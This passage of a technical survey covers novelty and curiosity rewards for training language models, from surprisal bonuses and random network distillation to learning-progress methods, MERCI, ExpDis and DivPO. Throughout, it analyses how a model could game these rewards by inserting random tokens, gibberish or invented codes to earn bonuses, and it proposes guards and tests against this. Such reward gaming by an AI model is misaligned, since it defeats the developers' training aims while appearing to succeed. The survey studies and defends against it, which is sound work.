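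A limit on average surprisal also lets some nonsense through. If ordinary text averages 2 bits per token and the limit is 4, an answer can contain 13% random tokens and still pass. If the model fills the rest with repetition at 0.1 bits per token, the share rises to 23%. Adding a lower limit doesn't exclude this mixture, because its average still falls between the two limits. Applying the limits to each short stretch of text would detect it, but might also reject names, numbers and quotations.

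### A bonus for surprising but correct reasoning

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference model for the opposite purpose. It gives a bonus for text to which this frozen model assigns low probability, but only in answers that a program has verified.

They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, on worked solutions to logic puzzles. They kept a frozen copy as the reference model. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzles and tested it on mathematics, which neither stage included.

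Answers ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so average surprisal hardly differed between correct answers to the same puzzle. Its standard deviation was 0.024 in natural logarithms. The researchers therefore averaged only the 100 most surprising tokens, which raised the standard deviation to 0.28. The reward is

R + 0.1 · clip((s − μ)/σ, −2, 2) for correct answers, and R otherwise

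where s is this top-100 average, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation among the correct answers to the prompt. The bonus therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the more predictable correct answers lose reward. Because the reference model is frozen, the standard of surprise does not shift as the policy changes.

The table gives results on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult problems, and average accuracy on the four kinds of puzzle used in training.

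| Training | One answer correct | At least one of 32 correct | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Worked solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 32.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| The same with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 56.8% |

The seven-point gain over plain reinforcement learning is uncertain. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other model missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. If both were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur in 23% of such comparisons. The reported result also comes from the training step at which the bonus did best on mathematics, which makes the 36.0% figure somewhat too high. On two easier problem sets, the bonus changed the score by +1.3 and −2.0 points.

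The text that earned the bonus seems to have been at least partly meaningful. Plain reinforcement learning had cut the rate at which the model rejected an idea and backtracked from 0.41 to 0.08 times per answer, and the bonus restored it to 0.41. In one geometry problem, 14 of 32 answers from the plain model incorrectly gave the obtuse angle between two vectors. A correct answer from the model trained with the bonus began with the same calculation, checked it repeatedly, and then stated that the angle between two lines is the acute one. But this pattern does not explain most of the gain. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, just 3 of its 24 correct answers contained the combination of guessing and backtracking that the researchers looked for.

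The formula still allows degenerate solutions. A hundred random tokens would make up only 0.4% of a 25,000-token answer, but they could fill the top 100 and earn the full bonus as long as the final answer was correct. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, is too weak to prevent this. An answer one standard deviation above the average gains 0.1, while the penalty for the extra surprisal in its top 100 tokens is at most about 0.03. The cap of 0.2 limits the incentive, and training was short, with the best mathematics results at step 15. The classifier that counted backtracking had no category for gibberish, so a small amount would probably have gone unnoticed.

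In smaller trials, an entropy bonus and the frozen-reference bonus both peaked at 28.0% on the mathematics test. Results with the entropy bonus worsened after step 5, whereas training with the frozen-reference bonus remained stable to step 20.

### Novelty as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse the sign of the curiosity reward. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. The more answers there are, the likelier it is that one of them exploits a flaw in the reward model. Their method, called caution, selects the answer with the highest value of

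r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the reward model's score. T is a layer of internal activations in the frozen reward model, and P is a smaller network trained to predict those activations on typical answers. As in random network distillation (RND), a large error indicates unfamiliar text, but here it lowers the score.

When used as a penalty, the persistent RND error that kept the agent in front of the television would instead steer it away from noise.

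Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K problems and then chose among 512 answers from a three-billion-parameter model. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them multiple-choice, so 1.7% is worse than guessing. Part of the benefit probably comes from answer format. In one printed example, a wrong answer that lacked the required four hash signs was the reward model's top choice out of 1,000. Caution moved that answer down to 996th.

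Accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9% when the target was a random network, as in ordinary RND, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's activations in the same test. Larger predictors matched the target more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they could also predict the activations for unfamiliar text.

Yu and colleagues did not use caution in training or combine it with a novelty reward. Rewarding and penalising the same error would cancel out, so a combined method would have to reward answers for differing from the model's other answers and penalise them for differing from ordinary good text. The candidates in this experiment came from an ordinary model, so the results do not show how well caution would work against a policy trained to get around it.

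### Good text that the reference model finds improbable

Every bound on improbability also excludes some good text. An original metaphor, a proof by an unusual method or a sentence in a rare dialect can be improbable under the reference model, and these are the kinds of output a novelty reward is meant to encourage. McCoy and colleagues measured a perplexity of 89.4 for human text, so a ceiling below that would have rejected typical human writing.

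Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the model's own, rejects better answers for being slightly unfamiliar. Caution has the same weakness to some degree, because it penalizes unfamiliar answers whether or not they are good.

The KL formula shows how the difficulty depends on the judge. Suppose a good but unusual answer has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a piece of nonsense has 10⁻⁶. If the total reward for the good answer is δ higher, the odds of the good answer against the nonsense after training are

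10⁻⁶ · exp(δ/β)

If the judge gives both answers the same reward, δ is zero and the nonsense stays a million times more probable at every β. If it gives the good answer a higher reward, lowering β shifts probability towards that answer, which becomes more probable than the nonsense once β falls below δ/13.8. A weak KL penalty is therefore better when the judge is reliable, and a strong one when it tends to reward nonsense.

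Researchers can also update the reference model during training, so that the KL penalty stops discouraging text to which the original reference model assigned low probability. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) does this while teaching a model to reason in another language, since a penalty based on the original reference model would discourage the change. Removing both the updates and the KL penalty substantially lowered performance.

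With a novelty reward, each reset would also let the model drift further towards nonsense. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises the odds of worthless text to 0.02. If the trained model becomes the new reference and the reward advantage stays the same, a second round multiplies the odds by 22,000 again, to 485, the same as a single round at half the penalty.

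## Rewarding learning instead of surprise

A KL penalty lowers the total reward for random text, but the novelty reward for it stays high. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed basing the reward on how much the predictor improves (learning progress) instead of how wrong it is. Static should then get no reward, because the predictor cannot keep getting better at predicting it.

### Schmidhuber's formula

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, restate the proposal in a simple one-step form:

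rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ₊₁)

Here e is the error in predicting what follows state sₜ and action aₜ. The predictor is θₜ before one training step on that event and θₜ₊₁ after it.

This form of the reward has a weakness with random outcomes such as coin flips, because it tests the predictor on the same flip it has just trained on. Suppose heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the predictor guesses 0.5, and each training step moves its guess a tenth of the way towards the outcome. If the coin lands heads, the guess moves to 0.55, the error drops from 0.5 to 0.45, and the reward is 0.05. Tails gives the same reward, so the predictor keeps receiving about 0.05 per flip forever. It makes no progress, though, because on a fresh flip a guess of 0.55 is wrong by 0.45 half the time and by 0.55 the other half, so the average error is still 0.5.

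Later methods avoid the noisy-TV problem by estimating how much of the prediction error is noise, or by testing the predictor on data it has not trained on.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, the published version of the work that found the trap in Bank Heist, train one network to make two predictions. The first is the average next observation μ̂, and the second is the variance Σ̂ around it. The bonus is

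rₜ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − μ̂‖² − η·Tr(Σ̂)

where Tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the predicted variances and η is a weight, normally 1. For the coin, the squared error is ¼ and the variance is ¼, so the reward is zero.

The network has to learn the variance from the same data. Its training loss divides the squared error by the predicted variance and adds λ times the variance's logarithm, which keeps the network from predicting high variance everywhere. The test environment was a small grid world of connected rooms, where the noisy TV was an otherwise useless action that filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. With λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the TV and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the TV and 5 with it.

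The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error divided by λ. In theory, λ = 1 therefore subtracts the right amount, and λ = 0.1 subtracts ten times too much. In this test, the method worked only with λ = 0.1, helped by a rule that raised negative rewards to zero. It was less sensitive to λ in Super Mario Bros. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, and random text is always unfamiliar.

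*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett et al., 2022) removes noise from the reward after the outcome is known. One network receives the outcome and produces a code for whatever was unpredictable about it. A second network then predicts the outcome from the state, the action and this code. For a coin flip, the code is "heads" or "tails", so the prediction is perfect and the reward disappears. Training also keeps the code independent of the state and action. Otherwise, the code could describe the whole outcome, and even learnable events would earn no reward.

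### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues measure progress more directly in Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method they were testing when RND was caught by random numbers in the hill-climbing task. LPM has two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation and trains at regular intervals. The error model g learns, from a short queue of recent errors, how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model was on average in each situation. The reward is

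rₜ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

where oₜ is the current observation and εₜ is the current dynamics model's error on the observation that has just arrived, measured as the logarithm of the mean squared error. The dynamics model has not yet trained on this observation, so it gets no credit for memorising it. On static, both terms settle at the same level and the average reward is zero.

An idealised version of this reward is provably at least a constant times the information gained about the model, and is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. The proof gives only a lower bound on the reward, so a large reward can still accompany a small gain.

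One test of LPM used a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. In one version, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited an average of 1,340 states over ten runs, the most of any method. In a version without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states led with 1,276, while LPM's reported average implies about 1,269. LPM thus did slightly better with noise than without it, which suggests that small differences here are due to chance.

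In the hill-climbing task, LPM covered 67.0% of the cells when the noise control was available. A method based on disagreement between several predictors covered 61.0%, and variance subtraction covered 13.2%. LPM's coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over five runs, so its lead over disagreement is uncertain. Without noise, disagreement was clearly better, covering 91.2% of the cells while LPM covered 76.5%.

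### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang object that progress on the latest event doesn't show what the model has forgotten about other events. They start with the improvement summed over every event the agent has seen, which would take too much computation to calculate at each step. Over a whole training run, however, most of the terms cancel. If the error on one event goes from 8 to 5, then 3, then 2, the improvements of 3, 2 and 1 add up to 8 − 2 = 6. The reward for each visit is therefore the error at the time minus the error at the end of training.

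Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the world model's error just after each update, and the reward is

rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − φ(sₜ, aₜ)

where φ is the critic's estimate. Setting φ to zero gives the old reward for surprise. Replacing it with the error after a single update gives the one-step progress reward.

They tested the method in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

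| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| The same with the true noise level | 1.74 |

Rewarding one-step progress avoided most of the damage but still did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to single samples being unreliable. The coin example suggests a second cause, since training on a random pattern lowers the error on that pattern, which this method rewards. Curiosity-Critic spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement.

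The test was easy for the critic because the noise, unlike random text, had a fixed location. The critic only had to learn which cells were noisy, and after 400 steps its estimate for them was within 5% of the true level.

### Conditional Information Gain

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, estimate how much an event would teach the model before it happens. Five networks with different starting weights predict the next state. They disagree where data are scarce. With enough data they should agree even about static, because they all learn to predict its average. The Conditional Information Gain reward is

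rₜ = log(Kₜ + n − qₜ)

where Kₜ is the disagreement at step t, n is the estimated noise level, and qₜ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same planned sequence already account for. Suppose K is 9 and n is 1. The first step earns log 10 = 2.30. If a second step would resolve exactly the same disagreement, q is 8.1 and the step earns only log 1.9 = 0.64. Added up over the sequence, the rewards equal a log-determinant, the same kind of measure that DQO applies to response groups. Here it measures disagreements instead of embeddings.

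Three of the twelve tasks were grid worlds with a television, meaning that dropping an object randomly changed the colour of the floor or, in one task, of an orb. RND and four other methods almost stopped completing these tasks. CIG and plain disagreement still completed them, CIG more often. Without the television, one of those five methods had completed one of the tasks about twice as often as CIG.

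Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a television in Super Mario Bros. trapped an agent rewarded for disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, especially when the screen showed random pixels. This conflicts with Joseph and colleagues' description of disagreement as immune to such noise by construction. The networks agree about static only after training on enough of it, and they may still disagree about new frames.

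### Can a predictor make progress on random text?

These methods remove environmental randomness. Plain text generation has none, so hindsight curiosity would have nothing to remove. A progress reward for text needs another prediction task. The obvious choice is to predict the tokens of the policy's answers with a separate language model trained on those answers.

Suppose the reward is the drop in an answer's surprisal after the predictor has trained on it. A large network can memorise a string of random tokens by training on it enough times. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a hundred such tokens start at about 1,720 bits or more, and memorising them can bring this close to zero. A hundred ordinary tokens at 2 bits each can drop by at most 200 bits. Random text would therefore earn over eight times as much reward, and could keep earning it because there are always new random strings to memorise.

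The same problem appears with a single small training step. If L(y) is the surprisal of answer y and η is now the learning rate, the improvement on y itself is approximately

η‖∇L(y)‖²

where ∇L(y) is the gradient, the direction in which the predictor's weights change L(y) fastest. This is never negative, and it tends to be large for text the predictor handles badly. The improvement on a different text z is approximately

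η ∇L(y) · ∇L(z)

which can be zero or negative. One random string teaches almost nothing about the next, apart from the fact that the tokens are random, which the predictor learns once. A progress reward for text should therefore test the predictor on text it has not trained on, as LPM does with observations.

This would also deal with an answer that ends in a new serial number, because the predictor would soon learn to count. Rewarding learning progress excludes text that the predictor cannot learn, but it would still reward worthless text that is both new and learnable. For example, a model could invent a secret code and use it consistently in several answers. A predictor that trained on some of those answers would improve on the others, and once the predictor had mastered the code, the model could invent another one.

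### Learned counts and the passages they favour

Published methods for language models mostly borrow other parts of curiosity research. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, propose MERCI, which extends visit counts to text. A state is the text up to a given token, represented by the internal activations of a second copy of the model. At each visit, MERCI draws a random list of 20 numbers, each +1 or −1, and trains a network f to predict the list from the state. The list is random, so the best prediction for a state seen n times is the average of its n lists. The mean square of such an average is about 1/n:

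‖f(s)‖²/20 ≈ 1/n(s)

Because similar texts have similar activations, they partly share their counts. The formula applies only to states the network has trained on, so the score of completely new text depends on how the network generalises.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the counter on the model's ordinary answers to mathematics problems and examined the highest-scoring tokens. Most belonged to new lines of reasoning, specialist mathematical terms, or Python code and its output. The model had no tool for running code in this task, so it must have made up the output. Some of the highest scores therefore went to text that the researchers regard as noise.

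MERCI filters the scores. It keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each answer, then keeps only those in runs of neighbouring tokens. A third filter, which the researchers adapt to each task, removes the bonus from unnecessary code, meaningless repetition and rare characters. The table shows results without these filters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The second column gives results for between 8 and 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

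| Training | One answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| Without the first two filters | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| Without the noise filter | 38.9% | 63.8% |

Without the noise filter, training with the bonus produced a worse model than training with no bonus. This is probably the closest result to a noisy-TV failure for learned counts in text, although we can't tell from the scores what kind of noise the model wrote. The filter also shares a weakness with the punctuation rules described earlier, because someone has to anticipate each kind of noise.

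MERCI also protects against noise by limiting the bonus. It adds the bonus to an answer's advantage A after GRPO has standardised the outcome rewards, and the total cannot exceed 1.5A if A is positive or 0.5A if A is negative. A below-average answer therefore stays below average. If all the answers are wrong, every A is zero and so is every limit, so gibberish gains nothing. CDE's cap failed in this case. The limit also means that MERCI gives no help on problems the model never solves.

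### Bonuses from hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the language model's own hidden states, the activations from which it predicts the next token. They average these over all tokens in an answer and compress the result to 512 numbers. The novelty of this vector is essentially the square of the elliptical bonus described earlier, except that in training the sum covers the current response group, including the answer itself. The bonus is always below 1, but nothing carries over from one group to the next. A model could therefore write the same mixture of sensible and meaningless answers every time without its bonus shrinking, as it would with visit counts or learning progress.

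The researchers first used the measure to choose varied answers from a large pool that the model had written without any training on the bonus. With Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, this made finding a correct answer over 50% more efficient on four mathematics and programming tasks, measured by the number of answers checked. They then used the bonus in reinforcement learning with a seven-billion-parameter model. With 80 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the trained model solved as many problems as one trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256.

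Tuyls and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers scored as much more novel when measured with the original model, though gibberish would too. The higher success rate shows that at least some of the novelty was useful, but not how much of the bonus went to useless text in the other attempts.

### Latent distilling

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of prediction error while a language model is writing, without training the model itself. A small network, the distiller, learns to predict the activations of the model's last layer from those of its first. It trains continuously on all the answers the model is writing in parallel, so its predictions become accurate for the kinds of text those answers already contain.

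The method turns the distiller's prediction into token probabilities q and compares them with the model's own probabilities p. The model then samples from

p_new ∝ p^(1+β) / q^β

where β sets the strength of exploration. Suppose the model gives one approach a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the distiller has learned to expect 0.9 and 0.1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 and 0.16/0.1 = 1.6, so the model now chooses the second approach 80% of the time.

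Meaningless tokens gain little from this. If both p and q are one in a million, the weight is also one in a million. A distiller that gives all tokens equal probability makes the model favour its likeliest tokens even more, because p is raised to a power above 1. A meaningless token becomes common only if the distiller gives it a far lower probability than the model does. The model's parameters also stay fixed, so it cannot learn to produce text that the distiller predicts poorly. Zeng and colleagues report equal or better chances of finding a correct answer within a given number of attempts in mathematics, science and programming, and more varied creative writing without a loss of coherence. These results do not show what would happen if the same error became a training reward.

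### A test with a source of random text

Tests of the progress and uncertainty methods included deliberate noise in images, grids and games. None of the three language-model methods appears to have been tested with a deliberately added source of random text. MERCI's trial without its noise filter comes closest, but the noise in that trial came from the model itself.

A direct test could give a model mathematics problems and a command that inserts 50 fresh random tokens into its answer, like the remote control in the noisy-TV problem. The checker would ignore the inserted text, and training would not treat those tokens as the model's own choices. A second command would insert the same ordinary passage every time, to show how often the model uses a command for reasons unrelated to novelty. A third would insert text in an invented code, with a new code replacing the old one every few hundred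 answers.

Separate runs would add different bonuses to the same outcome reward: surprisal, RND error, learned counts, progress on the same answer, and progress on answers the predictor had not seen. One run would have no bonus. The bonuses would need the same average size and spread at the start, and each would need repeated runs at several weights, since a weak bonus can look safe merely because it has no effect. The researchers would mainly measure how often the model used each command and how many problems it solved. They would also have to check for random text that the model wrote without any command.

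If the arguments above are right, surprisal, RND error and progress on the same answer will all favour the random tokens. Learned counts will favour them too unless the network groups all random text together. Progress on unseen answers should quickly stop rewarding the random tokens but reward the invented code again each time it changes. If it didn't reward the code either, learning progress would be a better guard against worthless variety than these arguments suggest.

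## Filtering novel samples before the final model learns from them

The guards described so far are meant to keep a model useful while it trains with a novelty reward. Another approach is to generate samples with that model and then discard it, since the reward may have damaged it. A second model, which never receives a novelty reward, learns only from the samples that pass a filter.

### An explorer and a student

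In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, published in October 2026, Saif Punjwani and Micah Goldblum of Columbia University call this approach Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis). They point out that a mathematics checker tests only a small part of what a language model can do. A model could forget most of its general knowledge and still earn full reward, so the reward can neither detect nor repair this damage.

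ExpDis starts with two copies of the same model. One of them, the explorer, trains with DAPO, so without a KL penalty. Its reward for an answer y is

r(y) = c(y) + λ·n(y)·[c(y) = 1] + o(y)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, n is the novelty and λ is its weight. The bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The last term, o, lies between −1 and 0 and penalises answers that come close to the length limit. A correct answer earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so novelty cannot lift a wrong answer above a correct one, however large λ is.

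When Punjwani and Goldblum applied the bonus to all answers, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage". They report no figures or examples, but DIVER's accuracy also dropped severely when wrong answers could receive its bonus.

The novelty term, n, is the prediction error of random network distillation on the explorer's own hidden states. The researchers average activations over the answer's tokens at three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Each layer has its own predictor and fixed random target, and n is the average of the three errors. The explorer's activations shift as it trains, so a familiar solution may look slightly new again after an update. The researchers also encode the answer without its prompt, so only the checker can filter out irrelevant text.

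The filter keeps an answer if its final result is correct, it ends within a token limit, and it contains no repetition loops. The researchers then take only the shortest remaining answer to each problem, and at most 500 answers per round. The student trains for two epochs to imitate the selected answers, then continues with DAPO and a reward for correctness alone. The explorer gets 200 steps of reinforcement learning and the student gets 100, so that their total matches the 300 steps of an ordinary DAPO run.

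Choosing the shortest answer should remove much of the padding that checkers missed in earlier experiments. If an explorer independently pads half of its correct answers and has eight for a problem, the chance that all eight contain padding is about 0.4%. If it pads 90% of them, the chance rises to 43%.

In the full version, several explorers train in parallel and the cycle repeats, with each round starting from the previous round's student. The weight λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. With the total number of steps fixed, gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds.

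### Results on small models

The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | One answer correct | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with the novelty reward | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO for four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| ExpDis, one round and one explorer | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8% | 83.0% |

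The full version beat DAPO by 6.2 points with a single answer and by 8.4 points with 64 attempts. It also raised single-answer accuracy from 62.6% to 66.5% with Qwen3-4B and from 29.6% to 34.8% with Ministral-3-3B.

The third row used the same correctness condition as the explorer, so it should show what happens when the final model receives the novelty reward directly. But the scores in two rows are suspiciously regular. For all three models and every reported number of attempts from 1 to 64, the third row's score is three quarters of the way from the untrained model's score to DAPO's, and the longer DAPO run's score is halfway between those of DAPO and one-round ExpDis.

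Both patterns hold to within about 0.01 points. Separate training runs would not produce such regular results, so the two rows look like interpolations rather than measurements, and the paper does not explain them. They are weak evidence that a direct bonus lowers mathematical accuracy or that longer training cannot catch up. Several gated rewards described earlier raised accuracy within a single run. The comparison between DAPO and ExpDis shows neither pattern.

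Ablations suggest that the student needs both the filter and its own later reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.1% and one-round ExpDis scored 52.8%. Removing either the filter or the later reinforcement learning lowered the student's score to 49.8%. Each of these gaps is smaller than one of the 30 problems. In a separate test with three explorers, the checks beyond correctness raised the five-benchmark average only from 48.95% to 49.47%.

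### Damage outside the checker's reach

Punjwani and Goldblum also tested general knowledge, logical reasoning and instruction following. The model with the direct novelty reward fell below the original model on these tests, while ExpDis avoided the decline. They call the drops modest and speculate that larger training runs would do more harm.

Reasoning faithfulness, which measures whether the steps of an answer logically support its conclusion, also tended to fall while the explorers trained, though the drop was mild by the last round. The measure comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which found that variety alone did not predict which models would do well on new problems. Llama models gave more varied answers than Qwen models throughout training and reached full training reward sooner, but they improved less on new problems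 and their reasoning often failed to justify their answers. An explorer whose answers become more varied and less faithful could be becoming more like the Llama models.

The next table shows how the novelty weight affected one-round ExpDis with Qwen3-1.7B. The 4-gram columns give the share of distinct 4-grams across a model's answers to the same AIME problem, and the other columns count distinct final answers.

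| λ | Explorer, 4-grams | Explorer, final answers | Student, 4-grams | Student, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.6 | 0.35 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 12.6 | 0.36 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 16.3 | 0.34 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 23.6 | 0.28 | 7.9 |

Each AIME problem has one correct answer, so at λ = 2 the explorer gave at least 22 different wrong answers per problem on average. Only correct answers could earn the bonus, but the wrong answers became more varied too. The student did not show this extra variety. Its figures at λ = 2 were below those of the untrained model (0.31 and 8.9), and its accuracy was highest at about λ = 0.5.

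Over successive rounds, the student's accuracy rose and its wording became less varied, but its solutions used more distinct approaches. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained for DARLING identified about 14 approaches per 100 answers in the full version, compared with 10 before training. Punjwani and Goldblum conclude that lexical diversity is not a useful target for exploration, which fits the poor record of word-overlap rewards in mathematics.

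### Why the student has separate weights

Other methods separate exploration from the final answers without a second full model. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) adds instructions to the prompt during exploration, then trains the same model to answer without them. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that changes the model's token probabilities during training, then removes it afterwards.

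*R²PO* rewards its small network more for outcomes that are rare in a response group. If seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one gets a score of 1 and each correct one gets 1/7, before standardisation. Gibberish could get the higher score. The main model trains on these samples, but its reward is for correctness and format, so it should learn to avoid the gibberish. With Qwen2.5-3B, *R²PO* reached 45.6% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 42.2% for GRPO.

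Separate weights may not isolate the student completely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied this by telling one model to love a certain animal, then training a copy of the original model on number sequences the first model had written. In one setting, the copy named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals, up from 8.9% before training.

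The effect nearly vanished when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, and it vanished entirely when they updated all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. A preference for strange text could in principle pass to the final model through correct solutions in this way, but these results suggest that such transfer is unreliable. The ExpDis experiments did not test for it.

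### Filtering errors in both directions

A correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that go through confused steps and then suddenly state the right number. In another example, a model wrongly finds x = −5 instead of 5 but still gives the correct answer because the question asks only for the absolute value. ExpDis's filter would accept both kinds of solution if they were short enough.

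Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a stricter filter on a four-billion-parameter model that repeatedly trained on its own solutions to school mathematics problems. The filter checked the arithmetic, the consistency of intermediate values and basic constraints, and it rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. With these checks, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.0% over five rounds. With a check of the final answer alone, accuracy peaked at 86.6% and ended at 85.8%. The checks rely on simple text patterns, so some rejected solutions may have been sound.

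A filter can also discard useful attempts. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, worked on programming problems that their model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They had the model list several approaches to each problem and then write one solution per approach. They then trained new models on selected solutions and tested them on hard problems from two other benchmarks. The last column gives the share of these problems that the new models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

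| Solutions used in training | Samples per problem | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2% |
| Ordinary, correct only | 64 | 7.9% |
| Varied approaches, incorrect only | 4 | 14.8% |
| Varied approaches, correct only | 4 | 17.5% |

Filtering for correctness still helped, but the model learned more from failed attempts at sensible approaches than from correct ordinary attempts. The failed attempts came from a model that earned no novelty reward, so an explorer's wrong answers may not be as useful. In ExpDis, training on unfiltered answers removed the gain.

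ExpDis also discards some original solutions because it favors short ones. If an explorer finds a standard solution of 400 tokens and an original one of 900, the student trains only on the standard one. It never trains on two methods for the same problem within a round. A correctness filter needs a checker, so this version of ExpDis cannot be applied directly to stories or open-ended advice.

### Choosing unusual answers from a pool

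*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that also works for creative writing. The model writes N answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The threshold ρ is a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within that percentage of the highest score form the good set, and those equally close to the lowest score form the bad set. If the scores run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25%, answers scoring at least 8 are good and those scoring at most 4 are bad.

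DivPO then pairs the most unusual good answer, y₊, with the most ordinary bad answer, y₋. Training minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, β is 0.1 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This favours y₊ over y₋ by more than the reference model does. The loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which normally pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO does not train against unusual nonsense, because it always rejects the most ordinary bad answer. It relies on the threshold to keep nonsense out of the good set.

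In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to suggest five words for a story with a given title. They sampled 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles and counted an answer as unusual if the model gave it a low probability. The table shows the number of different words in 16 answers (at most 80) and how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

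| Training | Different words | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

At ρ = 50%, the good set includes the upper half of the score range, and the resulting model was worse than the original. The same reward model selected the training answers and scored the results, so the comparison could miss faults that the reward model tends not to detect.

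Some odd language got through at ρ = 30%. The original model wrote full stories from DivPO's keywords, and the printed examples include the non-word "Chimarera" and the phrase "luminesce interventions". These probably came from the keywords, since selecting for low probability favours rare and malformed words.

Li and colleagues compared DivPO with methods that learn from new samples throughout training. DivPO won 43.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, a rate about five percentage points lower than GRPO with a quality reward and twelve lower than DARLING. On NoveltyBench, its responses had 4.34 different meanings per prompt, about twice as many as GRPO's but fewer than DARLING's.

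### How far a fixed pool can amplify noise

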